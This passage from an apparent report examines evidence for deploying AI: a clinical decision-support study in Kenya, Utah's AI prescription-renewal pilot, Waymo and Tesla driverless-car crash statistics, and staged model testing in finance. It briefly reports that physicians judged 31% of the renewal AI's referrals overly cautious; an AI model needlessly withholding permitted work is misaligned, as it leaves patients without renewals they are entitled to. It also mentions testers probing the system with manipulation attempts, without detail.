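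### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) studied a system with much less control. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them if it detects a possible mistake. The clinician decides how to respond. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared visits with clinicians who had the tool to visits with clinicians who didn't.

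Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All of those clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved the care they gave. Korom and colleagues attribute the results partly to Penda's active encouragement to use the tool and to a design that fitted the clinicians' existing work. Another chain that only installed the software might see less benefit.

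The raters judged visits from the written record, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write better records, so some of the improvement could be in the notes. But a missing detail in the notes can itself lead to bad treatment. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The tool may still have helped them, since most primary care patients get better anyway and a small benefit would be hard to detect. If 4% of patients would normally still be unwell a week later and the tool lowered that to 3.5%, a randomised trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients. The evidence supports using the tool as a second check where a clinician stays in charge, but provides very little information about what the model would do alone.

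### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah plans to give AI much more independence. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system asks patients about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in their health, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum commentary, reports that 192 drugs are eligible.

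The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three phases:

- Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's application relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner, so the study only weakly supports the claim in Utah.

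Utah later changed the first gate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The state must still approve each advance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* already described a separate count for each class in January 2026. The state also removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide from the list of drugs.

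About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That adequately addresses concerns about patients in the first phase. But the board was mainly concerned about renewal without a physician's oversight, and safe results under full review don't show whether that would be safe.

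Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

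The 97% is less reassuring than it seems because only the rejected renewals got a second review, which could only raise the figure. If a second physician had also checked the approved renewals and independently questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of all renewals. But asking for more information doesn't mean that a renewal was dangerous, and physicians disagree with each other too. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

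The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it started. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The agreement ends in October 2026 unless the state extends it.

### What 250 clean reviews would prove

If physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no dangerous ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals is 1.2%, or about 1 in 84. At that upper bound, a service that handled 100,000 such renewals a year would make about 1,200 dangerous ones. A system that makes one dangerous renewal in every 1,000 has a 78% chance of passing the review without an error.

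Prior confidence doesn't help much either. If an assessor starts 90% confident that dangerous renewals happen at most once in 10,000 renewals, 250 clean renewals support only 92% confidence that they happen at most once in 1,000. If the next 1,000 renewals are also clean, the classical bound falls to about 1 in 420. But in that phase the pharmacy receives the prescription before the physician reviews it, so patients may already have taken the drug before anyone notices a mistake.

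Counting by group is a clear improvement on the original rule, under which 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets could have cleared the system for antidepressants. The same problem can still arise within a group. The drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the powerful anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a clean record made up mostly of aspirin renewals is weak evidence about the other two. The new rule also counts prescriptions, not patients. Doctronic reports that many people return for a second or third prescription, so 250 renewals may come from far fewer than 250 people, and renewals for the same patient aren't independent.

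The physicians also judge each renewal from the information the AI collected. If the AI fails to ask about a new symptom, the physician may have no reason to object. To catch such failures, physicians would have to interview some patients themselves or follow them for several weeks.

Doctronic's signed agreement lists measures such as how often its AI agrees with physicians, but sets no pass marks for them. Legion Health's pilot, also in Utah, does have pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first pass mark allows up to four disagreements, which would support a claim that the true disagreement rate is below about 3.6%. The second allows up to nine, which would lower that bound to about 1.6%. If both companies count disagreements in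 the same way, Doctronic's reported agreement rates of 91%, and 97% after second opinions, would both miss Legion's first pass mark.

Utah's pilot also has no comparison group. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that's true, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be safer than ordinary practice even if it makes some errors. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, has gone further and called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The state could test the more modest claim by randomly assigning renewal requests to the AI or to the usual process, then comparing missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. Measuring how often the AI agrees with physicians can't test that claim, because it assumes the physician's decision is correct.

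## What have the miles driven by driverless cars shown?

Nobody can randomly assign a city's traffic to human drivers and machines, so evidence about driverless cars comes from comparing their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Waymo has the longest record in the United States. It reports on its safety page that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance.

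### Waymo's route to driverless service

Waymo began in 2009 and tested its cars for years with trained operators ready to take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of this supervised driving. To account for collisions that the operators prevented, the company also simulated what the car would have done without them and counted the simulated collisions. Waymo considered this distance enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions.

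Public driverless service started in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people typically report to the police. Human drivers on similar streets have about four per million miles, so the record was encouraging. But it was weak evidence, because an average driver would have had a 23% chance of doing as well.

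Waymo's cars drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, four times as many as in all earlier years together. The total reached 170.7 million by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and the cars drove another 100 million miles in the next six months. By the reasoning behind the confidence horizon, the 2024 expansion depended heavily on what Waymo already believed about its cars. The expansion in the first half of 2026 depended less on those beliefs because it added only 59% to a long record.

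### Building the human benchmark

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo selects the crashes in these reports that involved an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, whoever was at fault. It relies on police reports for serious injuries and deaths. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touched the Waymo or the car was legally parked, because police data on human drivers don't count such vehicles either.

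The figures for human drivers come from state police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its service uses. It excludes freeways because it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so these results don't apply to driving at freeway speeds. A later section covers Waymo's freeway pause.

A fair comparison with human drivers also has to count the same thing for both. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's record counts each Waymo that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

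Crash rates also differ within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the human rate in the districts where its cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way because the mileage data are yearly averages.

The last step corrects the human benchmark for injury crashes that were not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any crashes missing from those human records make Waymo look worse by comparison.

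### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo publishes differences and percentages, which can be used to calculate approximate crash counts. It reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8%, so the expected number is about 58 (55 ÷ 0.948) and Waymo had three. The rates for each city imply that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
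|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Three events are enough to support a firm conclusion because 58 would have been expected if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers. Chance would usually move that count up or down by no more than about 15, and the probability of three or fewer events would be less than one in a billion billion. The 95% confidence interval around the three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of 85% to 99% from the expected 58.

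Chance therefore can't explain the gap, though a biased comparison could explain some of it. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the data to be compatible with no difference. Missing cases could also matter, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. If three of these unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

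Earlier updates gave reductions of 92% at 170 million miles (Waymo) and 94% at 220 million (Waymo (2026)). These totals overlap, so they are not separate confirmations. But the percentages are consistent with the count staying at three since the end of 2025, when human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes over the same distance.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Any that occurred are included in the three serious crashes. The study described below found that human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads. At that rate, they would have had about six over the distance Waymo has driven. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, Waymo would need to have had no more than one fatal crash. If its true rate were half the human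 rate, it would have a 20% chance of a count that low. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure assumes that the car doesn't change over that distance.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate more plausible, but fatal crashes that people had can't reveal the kinds that only a machine would have.

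### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles.

Teoh and colleagues allowed for crashes that people don't report by removing minor incidents from the automated vehicles' count, whereas Waymo raises the human count. They began with 1,692 federal records from all companies, which described 977 incidents once duplicates were deleted. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736. For each of these, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. At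 least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

Only 22% passed this test, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes. They hit the vehicle in front 91% less often, and other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often, although the 40% difference could be due to chance.

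The result depends heavily on this filtering. Without it, the driverless Waymos had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which would make them look 83% worse than people. The researchers filtered cautiously. Of the 64 crashes they counted, they classed only 25 as clearly reportable and the other 39 as "maybe". With the clear cases alone, the reduction would be 88%.

Their main weakness is that the companies wrote the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that used a language model to read the federal reports, found that the text often left out important facts. Of the crashes in which a police agency was involved, the model classed 47% as not reportable, almost always because the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues could also consult the coded fields, and human readers may do better than the model, but they could still miss a crash that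 a company had played down.

### Why 81% and 82% agree so closely

The two figures for injury crashes come from different calculations, so their close match isn't an exact confirmation. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77. The IIHS method counts fewer minor injuries among Waymo's crashes and doesn't add unreported ones to the human total, so both rates are lower and the ratio is almost the same.

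The next table compares the human benchmarks, in injury crashes per million miles. The fourth column shows Waymo's benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes, which makes it comparable with the IIHS rate.

| City | Waymo's own rate | Waymo's human benchmark | Benchmark without correction | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
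| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The benchmarks agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times higher. A likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where it carries most of its passengers. Waymo's method probably better reflects the conditions its cars face, but the choice of method matters because San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. With the IIHS rate for that city, corrected for unreported injuries, the total avoided would fall to about 440 and the overall reduction to 71%.

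The claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers therefore holds when the benchmark changes, but the exact number of crashes avoided depends on the benchmark. Waymo (2026) wrote in an October post that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Each injury crash hurts at least one person, so it is reasonable to count at least one person for each crash avoided. But 841 is an estimate, and the true number could well be lower.

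Austin was the exception in the IIHS results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 4% more crashes there than human drivers had (the preprint rounds this to 3%). That estimate is based on two Waymo crashes in roughly 560,000 miles, neither of which caused a reported injury. The data are compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes to almost four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

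Neither comparison fully matches the streets that Waymo's cars and human drivers use. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the human records often lacked a speed limit. Crashes on slower roads tend to be milder. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', so its cars may do a larger share of their driving at night, when driving is riskier.

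### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo chose the outcomes, built the benchmark and supplied the mileage. To address the obvious suspicion, it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The IIHS study does check the benchmark, but it isn't completely independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd also worked with Waymo's John Scanlon on a list of good practices for such studies (Scanlon, Teoh and Kidd (2025), in *RAVE Checklist*), and they used Waymo's mileage because there is no other source. An error in the mileage is very unlikely to explain the result, though, because Waymo would have to have overstated its distance more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human one.

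Insurance claims are another source of evidence. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers in general. The study also helps answer the objection that Waymo runs new cars with modern safety equipment, while the average human driver has an older car. Compared with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that people in those newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so the age of the fleet explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

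Others accept the comparison but think the standard is too low. Streetsblog (2026) objected that the human average in the IIHS result includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for estimating its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average is the right comparison if a Waymo ride replaces an average driver's trip, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo needs a stricter one. Waymo also says that its safety case, not these statistics, should address whether its cars are "safe enough".

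Empty cars are a more serious problem because they have nobody inside to get hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample were empty. Jang found that, among driverless crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Leaving out the empty cars closed 42% of the gap in severity between automated and human-driven crashes.

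Waymo answers that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Empty seats therefore don't easily explain its 82% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment. Based on Jang's figures, Waymo's cars might have had 56% more injury crashes if all of them had been occupied, or about 285 instead of 183, which is still 72% below the benchmark. This estimate is rough because Jang's sample includes another company's cars, and trips with passengers may differ from trips without them.

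Empty driving also matters if the aim is to transport people. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have had 183 injury crashes for about 136 million miles driven with passengers, or 1.35 per million such miles. That would be 64% below the human benchmark, assuming that private cars rarely travel without a purpose.

### Failures that a total can hide

Driverless cars can have a good overall safety record and still do less well in some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of all their injury crashes. Jang looked at the mix of crashes across every company that reports to NHTSA, without using mileage, and reached a compatible result. Crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, and those involving a single vehicle, made up a much smaller share of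 crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

Koopman has stressed that a fleet can have unusual failures of its own. Suppose Waymo's cars had caused another 20 injury crashes by doing something no human driver does, such as misreading a particular kind of barrier. The overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%, a change few readers would have noticed. Engineers would still need to find the fault, and people living near those barriers would care about it more than about the average. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) mentions a real example, Waymo's recall of more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers.

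Some failures don't involve a collision. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a reposted Verge article (2026). The article notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrives late, crash statistics don't include the death. City-wide stoppages, covered later, can also cause harm that these statistics miss.

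Someone deciding whether the service reduces injuries overall should still give the total great weight, because it includes any unusual crash that injures someone. The objection is strongest when someone uses a good average to dismiss an investigation of a particular fault, or to predict what will happen when a fault affects many cars at once.

### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee on board who could stop it. By October the fleet had covered about 250,000 miles, but as Jacobs points out in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, Tesla did not say how often these employees had intervened. By February 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes there, two of which caused minor injuries. Using Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers, Fortune (2026) put the robotaxis' crash rate at four times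 the human rate.

Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026. In July it announced more than 380,000 of them with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Whatever "notable" means, that distance is too short to show much. At the human injury-crash rate Tesla now uses, an average driver would be expected to have about one injury crash over that distance and would have a 33% chance of having none.

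The record then grew quickly, as Tesla removed the monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The total reached one million miles by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), and 3.1 million by 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes the safety report Tesla published on those miles. The next table shows the report's results, with the probability that an average human driver would also have driven those miles with no injuries.

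| Event over 3.1 million driverless miles | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Tesla's count | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury collision | 9.1 | 0 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |

The last row is no evidence either way. Taken at face value, the first row is good evidence that Tesla's driverless cars cause fewer injuries than people do, but Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla describes one case it left out, in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone in the SUV went to hospital.

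That rule can be defended for measuring what the robotaxi caused, but the human estimate must then follow it too. Tesla's 9.1 is equivalent to 2.9 injury collisions per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for Austin is 3.25, and it includes every injury crash regardless of who hit whom. If Tesla's estimate is equally broad, it includes kinds of crashes that the robotaxi count leaves out. Adding back the one case that Tesla describes would give one injury collision against 9.1. This would still favor the robotaxis, but the data would support a reduction of at least about 48%, rather than at least 67%.

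The cars also drove in easier conditions than many human drivers face. In September the service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., avoiding the late hours when crash rates are high. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that the cars exceeded speed limits near schools, though none of those incidents involved a collision.

### What the crash reports add

By the autumn, NHTSA's file on automated driving held 43 crash reports about Tesla's robotaxis, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives their median speed before the crash as 1 mph and the highest as 29 mph. Eight recent crashes involved the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Four happened in the Austin service and injured nobody. The other four happened with test drivers at the wheel, including one at 53 mph, and two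 of them caused minor injuries.

It isn't always clear which of these categories a crash belongs in. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) describes all four Austin crashes as driverless, but AutoGuide notes that one of the cars had a safety monitor on board. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of the four test-driver crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the software did. A study like the IIHS one needs both full descriptions and mileage.

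Critics' claims about Tesla's robotaxi crashes are as hard to check as Tesla's own without mileage for the same cars and months. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles. Yet the number of crash reports roughly doubled after July, while driverless miles grew eightfold. Neither comparison settles whether the crash rate has risen, because the reports include cars with monitors and Tesla doesn't publish how far those cars drove in the same months. Tesla now claims more than 10 million "autonomous miles", but *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* (UA.News) notes that the company hasn't made clear whether this total includes supervised rides and earlier testing.

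### Why supervised miles can't stand in

Tesla's first 250,000 miles included four reported crashes, by Jacobs's count, but that record doesn't show how often the software would have crashed without the monitors. If the monitors prevented nine of every ten crashes, the software alone would have had 40, or one every 6,250 miles. If they prevented none, it would have had the same four, or one every 62,500 miles. Simulations like Waymo's can help tell these cases apart, but a count of takeovers alone isn't enough.

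Supervision can also make the software look worse than it is. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. One car hit a metal fence and the other hit a construction barricade. Fortune's fourfold figure therefore can't be applied to Tesla's driverless cars, and neither could a clean supervised record.

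Driverless cars in San Francisco have shown the risk of relying on tests with safety drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with safety drivers, taken together, crashed about as often as human drivers. Without safety drivers, Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 of human Uber drivers, while those of its rival Cruise had about 60. These rates include very minor contacts and rest on only a few dozen driverless crashes, but such a large difference between the companies is unlikely to be chance, and the combined results with safety drivers did not show it.

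## How does staged testing work in finance?

Financial firms use most of their AI models to trade securities, decide who gets a loan or flag payments that look fraudulent. They can test a new model more cheaply than a car company can test a car, because they already hold years of records to test it on and can send it a small share of live cases while the old model handles the rest.

A bank introducing a fraud model usually starts with a backtest on old payments, some of which the bank now knows were fraudulent. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions out-of-sample testing, on records the developer did not use to build the model, and out-of-time testing, on records from another period. Out-of-time testing is usually harder to pass, because fraudsters change their methods.

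The bank then runs the model on live payments without acting on its scores, and later compares those scores with customers' complaints. Traders call the equivalent stage paper trading. It leaves out more than the bank's test does because the orders never reach the market, so nobody knows whether another trader would have accepted the price or how far the order would have moved it.

In the next stage, the new model (the "challenger") decides a small, random share of real cases, and the existing model (the "champion") decides the rest. Suppose a bank has 1,000 fraudulent payments a day, and the champion would catch 70% of them and the challenger 75%. If the challenger gets 1% of payments, it handles about ten fraudulent ones a day. The bank needs about 640 for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement, which takes two months. With 5% of payments it takes two weeks, but a faulty model would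 do five times as much damage each day.

If the challenger outperforms the current model, the bank expands its use under exposure limits before moving to full use. For example, the bank may cap the value of payments the model can approve without a person checking. For a trading model, the limits apply to the size of its positions and its daily losses.

Trading models take much longer to test live because profits vary widely from day to day. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual ratio of 1, which would please most investors. Yet a firm would need about six years of live trading for an 80% chance of confirming, at 95% confidence, that such a strategy makes any money. A three-month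 trial can reveal faulty orders and unexpected costs, but most of the evidence of profit must come from the backtest.

### The best of many backtests

A computer can run a backtest in seconds, so a researcher can try hundreds of trading rules in an afternoon. Some will look profitable by chance, and the researcher will want to keep those, a problem called backtest overfitting. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) add that people tend to report only their successes, so an investor who sees one impressive backtest usually doesn't know how many others failed.

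Their correction starts from the ratio that luck alone would produce. If a researcher tries N independent rules and none of them has any real merit, the best one will have an expected Sharpe ratio of about

SR₀ = σ × {(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ × Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(N × e)]}

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratios across the rules, γ is Euler's constant (0.577) and e is 2.718. Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Z⁻¹[0.99] is 2.33 because 99% of the area under the curve lies below 2.33.

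Suppose the researcher tries 100 rules on five years of data. The first term is 0.423 × 2.33, or 0.98, and the second is 0.577 × 2.68, or 1.55, for a total of 2.53. For worthless rules, σ is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or 0.45. If all 100 rules are worthless, the best will still have an expected ratio of 2.53 × 0.45, or about 1.13, which is more than enough to please most investors. The table gives results for other cases.

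| Worthless rules tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

More data help, but older data come from a market that may no longer exist.

The deflated Sharpe ratio measures how confident a firm can be that its best rule is better than SR₀:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

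SR is the rule's observed ratio, T is the number of returns in the backtest, and Z converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. Both ratios must be per period, so daily returns require daily ratios. The denominator corrects for returns that don't follow a normal curve. Skewness, s, is negative if the rule has occasional large losses, and kurtosis, k, is above 3 if extreme days are unusually common. Either condition makes the observed ratio less reliable.

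If the best of the 100 rules has an annual ratio of 1.5, an investor who knew nothing about the other 99 would be 99.96% confident that the rule makes money. The rule's deflated ratio is only 79%, or 78% if s is −1 and k is 10.

The rule may still have value, because the deflated ratio tests whether its true ratio is above 1.13, and a firm might be content with anything above zero. The best of 100 worthless rules would reach 1.5 only about 4% of the time, so the rule passes this easier test at the usual 5% level. Harvey (2013) proposes a correction based on the easier test, which applies a "haircut" to the reported ratio. The simplest adjustment for multiple tests multiplies the probability that a worthless rule would do this well by the number of rules tried, which reduces the ratio from 1.5 to about 0.8.

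Either way, the firm has to know how many rules its researchers tried. If they tried 1,000 but report only ten, the firm will compare the best rule with a benchmark of 0.70 when it should use 1.46. Researchers should therefore log every backtest, including the failures. Variants of one rule count as fewer tries than the same number of unrelated rules, and someone has to estimate how many fewer.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *The probability of backtest overfitting*, measure overfitting by testing the selection process itself. An analyst could divide the price history into 16 blocks, pick the trading rule that did best in eight of them, and see how it ranks in the other eight. The analyst repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing the eight blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen rule ranks in the bottom half on the other eight blocks. For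 worthless rules, it is around 50%. *Backtesting and Validation*, a textbook chapter, teaches students to reject a strategy if the figure exceeds 5%. This is a sensible check on the researcher, but all 16 blocks come from the same history, so it can't show how the rule would do in a market unlike any of them.

### The Basel traffic light

Banks also use backtests to check their models of how much they could lose. A bank's one-day 99% value at risk is the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is a breach. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, devised a test that counts breaches over 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. A yellow or red result leads to questions from the supervisor and usually a higher capital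 requirement.

An accurate model has an average of 2.5 breaches a year. Now suppose a bank's losses stay within the model's figure on only 97% of days, so the model has three times as many breaches as it should. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly j breaches in 250 days is

C(250, j) × 0.03ʲ × 0.97²⁵⁰⁻ʲ

where C(250, j) is the number of ways to choose j days out of 250. For zero to four breaches, the chances are 0.05%, 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.8% and 7.2%. They add up to 12.8%, so about one in eight such models gets a green light.

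| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Accurate models rarely get a red light, but many mildly bad ones pass. A model with twice as many breaches as it should have gets a green light almost half the time. Counting breaches over four years would better separate accurate models from bad ones. If the supervisor allowed up to 15 breaches in 1,000 days, an accurate model would pass about 95% of the time and a 97% model about 0.2% of the time. But the bank would have to wait four years for the result, and would probably have changed the model by then.

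The number of breaches also doesn't show how large they were. A model that underestimates two losses by a factor of 20 gets a green light, while one that underestimates six by a few dollars does not. The count doesn't show whether the breaches came in the same week, which would suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. A bank needs separate tests for the size and timing of breaches.

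### Loans that fail later, and loans nobody made

A bank knows the next day whether its losses exceeded its value-at-risk estimate, but it may not know for years whether a loan was a mistake. In a six-month trial of a model for three-year loans, it sees only the first few payments. Early missed payments are a useful warning sign, especially of fraud and of borrowers who were already in trouble, but they are a poor guide to how people will cope if they lose their jobs in the third year.

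Banks never observe some outcomes, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose 10,000 people applied for loans and the old model approved 7,000 of them. A new model would also approve 7,000, including 700 whom the old model rejected. Of the 6,300 people whom both models approve, 252 defaulted, or 4%. If the other 700 would have defaulted at the same rate, the new model's overall default rate is 4%. If a fifth of them would have defaulted, it is 5.6%. From its records alone, the bank can tell only that the rate is between 3.6%, if all 700 would have repaid, and 13.6%, if none would have.

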